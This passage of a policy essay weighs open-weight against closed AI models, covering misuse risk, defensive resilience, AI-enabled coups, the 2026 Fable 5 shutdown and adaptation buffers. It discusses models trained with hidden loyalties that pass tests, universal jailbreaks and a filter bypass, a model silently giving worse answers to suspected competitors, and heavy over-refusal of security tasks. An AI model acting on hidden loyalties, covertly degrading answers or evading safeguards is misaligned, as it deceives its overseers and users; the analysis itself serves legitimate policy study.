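When the expected number of successful attacks is 1, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent before.

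The last row overstates the benefit of tight control because it counts only the 10,000 people who have the system. The rest of the billion keep their old chance of success and together still account for about 0.01 expected successes. Tight control therefore lowers the total about a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, rather than the hundred-thousandfold suggested by comparing the last two rows. That is still a large reduction, but it depends on several assumptions.

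One assumption is that people intent on harm are no more common among the 10,000 than elsewhere. Good vetting could make them rarer, but people planning harm have a reason to apply. If one vetted user in 10,000 were planning harm, this group would add 0.01 to the total, doubling it. Ivins worked in biodefence, so a scheme that admitted qualified researchers might well have admitted him.

The example also leaves out refusals and monitoring. Suppose a public service stops 99 of the 100 would-be attackers from getting useful help. Those 99 have the same chance of success as before, and the one who gets through has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successes is then about 0.02, nearly as low as under tight control, and a billion people can still use the system.

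It is doubtful that safeguards are that good. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. According to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for attacks when its investigators asked, including bombings and strikes on the electricity grid. Safeguards against biological weapons may be stronger, and Amodei calls Anthropic's filters for them highly robust. But *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a reply to his essay, objects that the kind of safeguards he relies on offer little protection in open-weight models, because users can train them away. The total for those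 models would therefore stay close to 1.

Defences also stay fixed in the example. If wide access helped defenders enough to cut an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of successes would fall to 0.1. The benefit would be smaller if the attackers acted first.

Finally, the example assumes that the people in charge of the system do no harm themselves. A 1 per cent chance that they cause a disaster of the same size would add 0.01 to the risk, a thousand times the figure in the table's last row. Amodei thinks powerful groups using AI to seize or keep power are probably a greater worry than lone attackers.

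*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, their success rate and the damage each successful attack does, and an estimate needs all three. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year from open-weight models that help with weapons of mass destruction. A one in ten chance each year of an attack that kills a million people would give the same figure. The estimate depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows, and its author is more worried about AI systems taking over than about this risk.

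### Objections to each premise

The premise that few people have both the ability and the will to carry out attacks is hard to dispute, but attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out, with skill mattering little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI forecast *AI 2027*, takes roughly this view in a discussion under *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t ...*, a post that criticises such forecasts for leaving out open-weight models. He doubts that many groups want to build a supervirus, but would be much more concerned if someone showed him about ten that wanted to and lacked only the expertise a model could provide. This test is reasonable, although it leaves out individuals acting alone and secret groups would be hard to count.

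The second premise, about ability, faces the objection that an attack needs more than advice. The attacker also needs equipment, materials and tacit laboratory skill, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can't do the physical work. Sources disagree about the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 or 14 people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a group with limited expertise that AI could have made far deadlier, while Amodei describes a skilled organisation that still couldn't make a contagious weapon. If Amodei is right, even capable people faced a high barrier, and a model would have to provide a great deal of help to remove it.

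Amodei argues that patient, interactive help can replace some of the practice, but only trials with real people can confirm this. Materials may be easier to obtain than one would hope. He cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. But that result also suggests requiring the companies to screen their orders, which would not restrict AI. Amodei supports such screening in addition to safeguards on models.

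On the third premise, about will, critics point to what terrorists have done. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted threats remain hypothetical. CTC Sentinel asks whether earlier hype about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction holds lessons for AI. Fear of prison, retaliation or losing supporters may also deter attackers. A contagious weapon could also infect the person who releases it.

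Amodei says the best objection to his view, though he rarely hears it, is that there is a gap between what attackers could do and what they choose to do. He still thinks this gap is weak protection. The hijackers of September 2001 spent a long time preparing and were willing to die, and only one person or group needs to have the motive for a biological attack. Deterrence also requires the authorities to identify the attacker, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make some attacks harder to trace.

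Violent groups use ordinary chatbots. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago, and the group now uses it in combat and daily operations. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) describes a teenager arrested in Montreal in August, who police allege used AI in possible planning for a school attack. These cases show that people intent on violence try the tools, but not that the tools let anyone do something on a new scale. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes the likely effect on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

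The fourth premise, about harms that cannot be undone or stopped in time, is strongest for contagious disease. A pathogen spreads by itself, whereas governments have to organise detection, treatment and vaccination for large numbers of people. The premise is weaker for computer attacks. Amodei thinks these are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have some hope of keeping up. But hackers could still do lasting damage, for example by wrecking large electrical transformers, which take years to replace.

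The fifth premise depends on the nuclear comparison, which is weakest on its most important point, how hard production is to control. One commenter in the discussion that Kokotajlo joined notes that many university engineering departments could reportedly design a simple atomic bomb. Control works because enriched uranium is hard to make and the plants are hard to hide. Training the largest models is similar, since it takes a huge building full of expensive chips. But once a model exists, others can sometimes improve it very cheaply. The commenter's example is a small open model that could compete with leading models in school mathematics after about $4,500 of extra training, a project too small for any inspector to notice.

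Model weights are easy to copy, unlike uranium. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Hardly anyone needs enriched uranium in everyday life, so restricting it has little effect on the public, whereas more than a billion people use AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that chip controls would be imperfect and aim to reduce the number of working chips smugglers obtain. This could still help after a model's weights leak, because an attacker with few chips can run only a few copies of a large model. Chip controls probably slow the spread of an ability and limit the scale at which it can be used. Uranium controls have largely contained nuclear weapons, but chip controls are much less likely to contain an AI ability permanently.

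### How a first attack might happen

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

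Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, told a university reporter that his group counts an event as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). The group took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. Casper expects the danger to come from biology, chemistry or computer security, the fields that companies and government institutes already worry about most. He also predicts that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

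The prediction about models would be wrong if attackers succeeded with a well-protected closed model, perhaps by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests. A fair test must define "poor safeguards" in advance, because any safeguard that failed will look poor afterwards. Investigators might also struggle to identify which model was used if it was downloaded, because its developer would have no record of the conversations. If the prediction is right, keeping a model's weights closed is not enough by itself, and a careless closed developer belongs in the same category as an open one.

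An attack may also use conventional weapons. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A conventional bomb can easily injure more than 50 people, and Government Accountability Office investigators obtained plans for bombings.

Forecasters think a serious AI-driven event is likely. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. The question covered more than terrorism, and its threshold was far lower than Bostrom's 15 per cent of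 humanity, which is more than 1.2 billion people. An attack that killed 60 people would be a good reason for better safeguards, but it would not justify the measures Bostrom considers for a threat to civilisation.

### The commercial interest

Companies that sell access to closed models benefit from this argument. Free open-weight models compete with their products, and a law that banned the release of powerful weights, or required safeguards that only the company running a model can maintain, would remove some of that competition. Anthropic's warnings are also part of its public image. Pazzanese notes that Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". This is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

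Anthropic's spending is some evidence that its concern is sincere. According to Amodei, its filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and a competitor could save that money by leaving them out. He gives this as a reason for government action, which would also raise his competitors' costs. His position therefore fits both a sincere concern and a commercial motive. Companies that release open weights or sell chips have commercial reasons to play down the danger.

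The general argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, since Joy and Bostrom had no such product to protect when they made it. But the estimate that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in parts of bioweapons work does depend on that trust, because it came from Anthropic's own tests. That estimate bears directly on whether the ability barrier is falling.

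## The case for wide access and against concentrated control

People who favour wide access make two arguments, often without distinguishing them. The first is that releasing a model adds little to the danger criminals already pose, and makes defenders stronger. The second is that tight control is more dangerous than wide access, because a small group with sole control of a very capable system could use it against everyone else.

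The arguments about defence and concentrated power need different evidence. If open-weight models turned out to help criminals a great deal, the argument about defence would fail, but the worry about power would remain. That worry would disappear if every company and government were trustworthy, but the argument about defence would still depend on whether open models help hospitals more than they help extortionists.

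### How much danger a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step method for estimating marginal risk and applies it to programs that search other software for flaws.

| Step | What the analyst does | Answer for automated flaw-finding, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Names the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws |
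| 2. Existing risk | Describes the danger without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools, and a single flaw is enough for them |
| 3. Existing defences | Describes how society copes now | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | Looks for harm beyond what other tools and closed models allow | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open-weight model |
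| 5. Ease of defence | Asks how defences could improve in response | Defenders can use the models too, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Assumptions | States what has to stay true for the answer to hold | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them, and more capable models do not shift the balance much |

They concluded that open-weight models added little risk here. They reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, and the images had already harmed people. Many of the models could also run on a phone, so nobody could realistically withdraw the models.

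Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six studies had therefore not shown that open models increase the risk, but this does not mean the risk is small. The group also says that its method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

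The answer on software flaws is nearly three years old, and models have since become far better at finding them. As the sixth step shows, the low rating assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, so it would no longer hold if attackers caught up. One way to keep defenders ahead is to give them the strongest models first, which means restricting access for everyone else. The 2024 analysis is therefore a poor argument for publishing the weights of a leading model on the day it is finished, though a better one for publishing a model when equally good ones are already in circulation.

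### Resilience and defensive technology

A society can also prepare for the spread of dangerous abilities instead of trying to stop it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people and organisations could change. Narayanan and Kapoor think stopping the spread of models is a fragile defence. Training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, so enforcers have to watch more and more people, and a society that relies on them has no other defence ready if they fail once.

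Some advocates of wide access would rather put defences close to the harm than in the model. A model that writes a polite business email cannot detect whether the email is part of a scam. The recipient's mail filter has a better chance because it can check the sender's address and the links. These advocates use "resilience" to mean the ability to limit such harms and recover from them, whichever model the attacker used.

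In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that slow-moving organisations will set the pace of change. They describe resilience as the most neglected part of society's defences. They want to prepare for a world in which very capable models remain widely available, which they expect to happen, and someone who would prefer tighter control could share that forecast. They also grant that slowing things down can provide valuable time. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Launch* similarly argues that AI safety researchers' instinct to stop dangerous abilities from spreading has led them to neglect defences for a world in which those abilities spread anyway.

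Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, based a programme on this reasoning in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. Inventors and funders would speed up technologies that protect people, particularly those that give nobody control over the people they protect. A mask or an air filter protects its owner without a central authority, whereas a surveillance network protects people only as long as its operators are decent.

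*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, adopts the programme and lists candidates for it:

- **Disease:** companies that make DNA to order would use AI to estimate whether a sequence could cause a pandemic, which could catch new pathogens as well as known ones. Cities would monitor sewage for any microbe that is increasing quickly, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill germs in the air.
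- **Software:** AI would rewrite old programs from the ground up and help to prove mathematically that important code behaves as intended. The authors worry most about old code that runs physical equipment at organisations with little technical skill.
- **Deception:** models would scan incoming messages for fraud and search computer logs for signs of a break-in.

Several of these measures would work just as well under tight control. A government can monitor sewage without letting the public download a model, and a ventilation engineer can install a lamp without using one. The programme is a reason for wide access mainly where thousands of scattered defenders have to do the work themselves, each on a system that only they know. This is largely the case in software security but mostly not in disease control.

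Timing is another difficulty, because a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, while fitting lamps in a country's public buildings takes years. Buterin seems to accept that defences might not be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested building the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

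### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, used one of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during the 2026 break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

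Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risks, calls this overstated. He points out that a hospital, unlike a gang of extortionists, cannot change its methods in a week. SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2 on computer security and biology tasks and found it a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the security test on it.

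Delangue and Papadatos describe different stages of a defence. Once someone fixes a flaw in a widely used program, the fix can protect every machine running that program, so stopping one attack could stop millions. But it protects only the machines whose owners install it, and the hospital may have to wait until it can safely take its equipment out of service. Open models help most with finding and fixing flaws, and much less with the slow work of installing the fixes on every machine.

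Closed models hinder some defenders. The request "find the flaws in this program" looks the same whoever sends it, so a filter that blocks attackers also blocks some people repairing their own code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately set its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that a later filter interrupted routine programming more often. Large organisations can apply for a less restricted version, but a volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of companies depend on may not know how to apply, or may not qualify.

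The safeguards on closed models are also uneven. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prompts get around a model's safeguards on a wide range of subjects. An open model adds less risk when the alternative is a closed model that anybody can trick. The developer of a closed model can still fix it for everyone, but only if the developer notices the jailbreak and cares enough to act.

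Some supporters of wide access have a financial interest in it too. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. The 2024 framework has 25 authors. Most are academics, but some worked for Hugging Face or for Meta, which was then releasing its Llama models as open weights. These ties matter less for the framework's six steps, which readers can check for themselves, than for judgments such as how well hospitals will cope.

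### How a few people could take power

Seizing a country has always required the help of many people. In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev but failed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Dictators who succeed still need soldiers, police, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order, leak a plan or work slowly.

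*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's help in staging a coup, and that three developments would make a coup easier.

1. **AI workers replace people who could refuse orders.** If AI systems do the work of officials and soldiers and obey whoever is in charge, a leader no longer has to persuade anyone.
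2. **Somebody hides a loyalty inside a model.** A company's chief executive, or an engineer with the right access, trains the model to serve them secretly. It behaves normally in tests and acts on its hidden loyalty only when the moment comes. If the company uses that model to help build later ones, it may pass the loyalty on.
3. **A few people get exclusive access.** Those who control the best model use it to plan, to hack and to design weapons while their opponents have nothing comparable.

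The three could combine. An executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model, sell it to the army as a reliable assistant, and use a stronger unreleased version to choose when to act. Commanders would believe they were in control until the systems stopped obeying them. An elected president could seize power more slowly by filling government offices with AI workers that never object, and then ignoring the courts.

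Much of this requires systems more capable than those of late 2026. Soldiers are hard to replace without large numbers of robots, and the best public model still falls short of a paid professional on most freelance projects. Surveillance can be done with much less capable systems. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million. A model with the judgment of a junior clerk can read messages day and night, so a government with enough computers could watch a whole country without hiring tens of thousands of people who might leak what they know. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of the kind the paper describes, and its argument relies on reasoning about what stopped earlier coups.

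*The Intelligence Curse* describes a slower danger that could arise without a plot. It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of some governments with large oil revenues to neglect their people. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and fairly content. That reason is weaker if the state is funded by oil, and might be weaker still if its income comes from AI workers.

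The analogy is imperfect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has looked after its citizens since, and democracies support pensioners who no longer work because pensioners vote. The argument therefore applies mainly to countries where elections are weak, or where a government could weaken them without facing strikes and resignations. Even in a strong democracy, though, people whose work nobody needs lose one way to pressure those in power.

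Drago and Laine think that centralising AI for safety is the most likely way to trigger the curse. They expect an AI disaster to produce calls for emergency powers, as past disasters have, and they doubt that anyone who gets such powers will give them up. They therefore strongly favour defensive technology, because preventing a catastrophe would remove the excuse to restrict access to AI.

### The June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5

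The United States had a real case of gatekeeping in June 2026, though it was much milder than a coup. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in some software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21 pm on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

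Accounts of the reason for the directive differ slightly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing a copy of the letter, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be accurate, because the letter named a kind of danger but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

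Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and a model from the Chinese open-weight Kimi series, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the trick Amazon found added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

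The legal basis was new. Export law covers handing over technology, and the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software over the internet was not an export. Fable 5's users never see its weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear, while the Harvard essay called it a considerable stretch to treat an exchange with a model as a release of the model's technology. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued.

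On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right in his final letter to bring the controls back, without saying what would justify this or offering a hearing or an appeal.

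The episode is good evidence that a few officials can withdraw a closed model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, on grounds they do not have to publish. It is much weaker evidence that they would use this power to dominate anyone. They gave it up after 18 days, under pressure from the company, its customers and members of Congress, though nobody outside the negotiations can say which of these mattered most. The episode also supports the case for concentrated control. If Amazon had found something truly dangerous, the government could have cut off access to the model that evening, whereas an open-weight model would have stayed on every computer that had downloaded it.

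Anthropic has itself acted as a gatekeeper. When it launched Fable 5, the model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI systems. The company reversed this policy after researchers protested. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's belief that it had the right to decide. Konwinski thinks good intentions cannot replace a system of government.

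Companies quickly used the ban to promote alternatives. According to Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Both companies had a commercial interest, but a hospital in Canada that lost a tool overnight would have had good reason to take their arguments seriously.

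### Shared weights and unequal computers

Open weights would have protected users from a sudden shutdown. It is less clear that they would protect anyone from a dictator, because running a model takes computers, and a few companies and governments own most of the powerful ones. Kapoor and colleagues conceded in 2024 that open models were unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. Konwinski, who wants a publicly supported research organisation to do leading-edge work openly, admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

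Suppose a government can run a million copies of a model and an opposition party can run a hundred. The party can get advice as good as the government's on whether a new law is constitutional, and a hundred copies are enough to search its office computers for signs of a break-in. But only the government can read every citizen's messages, answer every critic online and try thousands of designs for a new weapon at once. Sharing a model's weights therefore helps people understand issues and defend themselves more than it helps them compete with groups that can run many more copies.

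The hundred copies are unlikely to be of the same model, either. Open-weight models trail the public closed ones by three to seven months, depending on the measure. If both kinds keep doubling their time horizons every 3.6 months, as METR found for recent models, a model three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and one six months behind a little under a third as long. The real gap is larger, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep stronger models for internal use. Publishing the weights of older models therefore does little about exclusive access to the best current system, which is the risk *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

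Open weights are available to governments too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to Claude because the proposed terms would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In response, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which limited military agencies and defence contractors in using its products. Anthropic could refuse because it held the weights. If a model's weights are open, any government can download and use it without the developer's permission, including the governments most interested in surveillance.

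Wide access still gives some protection against the abuse of power. A government will find it harder to hide what it is doing with current models if many people know what those models can do. Wide access also lets a newspaper keep working after a company has cut off its account. These protections are much weaker than the balance of power that OpenAI's founders hoped for in 2015.

### Limiting the controllers without releasing the weights

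One remedy for unchecked control of AI is to place checks on those who control it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that developers could pursue many of the goals of open release by other means, such as giving outside researchers special access and involving the public in decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* also stops well short of recommending that companies publish everything. Its remedies correspond to the three dangers it describes.

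| Danger | Limit on the controllers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers that obey any order | Train them to refuse illegal orders and to serve no single leader | Whoever can retrain them can remove the refusals |
| Hidden loyalties | Let independent auditors examine the model, its training and the records of who changed it | Auditors may never try the situation that triggers the loyalty |
| Exclusive access | Give several independent institutions the strongest models at the same time | The holder may conceal that a stronger model exists |

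Auditors need access to a model's weights to check it for hidden loyalties, but the public doesn't. Publishing the weights would increase the chance of finding a hidden loyalty, because more people could look for one. But searching the weights cannot yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, and it cannot show whether the army is running the version that the auditors saw.

Sharing a model among institutions that don't answer to one another is more promising. A legislature, the courts and a few competing companies could all have the best model without criminals being able to download it. This would not equalise the institutions' computing power either, though a law could reserve some computers for them.

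American practice in 2026 fell well short of this. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government their strongest models before release. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the scheme lets the director of the National Security Agency set the secret standard for which models are covered and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The scheme is also voluntary mostly in name. When members of Congress asked whether companies would take part, Kessler replied that they now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose makers did not.

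Better rules are easy to imagine. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked what standard the Commerce Department had applied, who had done the tests, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same things (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A law could require answers to these questions before a shutdown, or within days of one in an emergency. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) wants Congress to define the shutdown power, and Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process.

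All of these limits depend on people in power obeying the law. They would probably have prevented the muddle of June 2026, but a leader who ignores the courts will also ignore an auditor. People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using it without a court's protection, which is the best reason to want some capable open models, even if they are months behind the leading ones.

### Which harm is easier to undo

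A mass-casualty attack is irreversible for the people it kills, but societies have usually recovered from such losses. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, yet the countries it struck kept their institutions and were growing again within a few years. A worse pathogen might make recovery impossible.

Many dictatorships end because the people who enforce them stop doing so, as in eastern Europe in 1989. If AI workers did the enforcing, dictatorships might no longer end this way. Tyranny can also cause mass deaths. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people in China. A permanent dictatorship could therefore be worse than almost any single attack. Most abuses of control would be much less serious. An 18-day shutdown, an unfair refusal or a secretly weakened answer does limited damage, which a court or a new policy can correct.

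Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish later. Taken alone, this favours waiting whenever the danger is uncertain. Drago and Laine reply that the option to publish may not last, because the people who would have to give up control benefit from keeping it. They cite the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary dictatorship gave Stalin the means to build a far stronger state.

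That is an extreme example, and democracies have given up emergency powers. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards when war broke out in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, seven years after the war ended. The difference was that British voters and judges could put pressure on their government, which the Soviet public could not do. A restriction on AI is easier to reverse if it has an end date that somebody other than the holder of the power can enforce. The order of 12 June had neither an end date nor any stated test for lifting it.

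## The case for restricting access for a limited time, and how long that time is

A restriction with an end date appeals most to people who think every restriction on AI will fail eventually. They expect that anyone determined enough will one day be able to run a model as good as today's best, so restrictions can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the ability would expose.

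*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this case. It argued that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful work along with harmful work. It called for society to adapt in addition to using these controls.

### Adaptation buffers

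In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a leading model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose programme borrows from the control of enriched uranium. She agrees with them that AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that some would try. But she thinks they are trying to restrict the wrong thing. A government can monitor the most advanced models by inspecting only a few companies, because those models need enormous computing power. Keeping a fixed ability away from terrorists, such as guiding a novice through an attack on the power grid, gets harder every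 year because the ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce.

To illustrate this, Toner imagines a world where a small atomic bomb takes less uranium to build each year. At first, inspectors could watch just the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would use the buffer to train critical infrastructure operators, build the best models' skills into common security software and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing factories to make vaccines quickly. Many of these measures involve no AI, though she is not an expert in either field and offers them as sketches.

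Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier. If tests showed six months in advance that models would be able to attack a certain kind of equipment, its owners would gain six months to prepare without anyone losing access.

A buffer has to leave time for repairs as well as discovery. If F is the time defenders need to find a flaw, R the time to write a repair and I the time to install it everywhere that matters, then the buffer B is long enough only when

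F + R + I < B

B starts on the day defenders can use the new model. Suppose they need one month to find a flaw in a hospital scanner's software, the manufacturer needs two months to write and test a fix, and the hospital updates its scanners every four months. In the worst case, the fix arrives after seven months. If an open-weight model with the same skill appears after five months, the hospital is exposed for two months, even though defenders found the flaw four months before that model appeared.

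Publishing a fix can put people who have not installed it at greater risk. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This was a controlled test, and browsers usually update themselves soon after a fix ships. Power and water systems can go years without an update, so attackers could use a published fix against them for much longer.

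### Why abilities spread

An ability can spread even if nobody leaks or publishes a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that chips get cheaper and that researchers keep finding ways to train a model with less computing. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

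They distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that more people can reach a given level of ability because its price falls. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the leader, can train a better model for the same money.

As an example with invented figures, suppose efficiency triples every year, and a model's ability depends only on efficiency and on how much its developer spends. A laboratory with $900 million is the first to train a model that can break into a certain kind of network. A smaller company has $100 million, a group of enthusiasts has $1 million, and none of these budgets change.

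| Year | Cost of training a model with this ability | Who can afford it | Year-0 cost of the laboratory's newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | Laboratory | $900 million |
| 1 | $300 million | Laboratory | $2.7 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | Laboratory, company | $8.1 billion |
| 7 | $0.4 million | Laboratory, company, enthusiasts | About $2 trillion |

The company gets the ability after two years and the enthusiasts after a little more than six. The laboratory stays ahead because its budget is always nine times the company's. A defender who can use the laboratory's newest model therefore has better tools than any attacker.

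In this example, people can use only models they train themselves. If the company publishes its weights in year 2, enthusiasts get the ability about four years early and pay nothing for training. The buffer therefore ends as soon as one developer with the ability publishes its weights, even if all the others keep their models closed.

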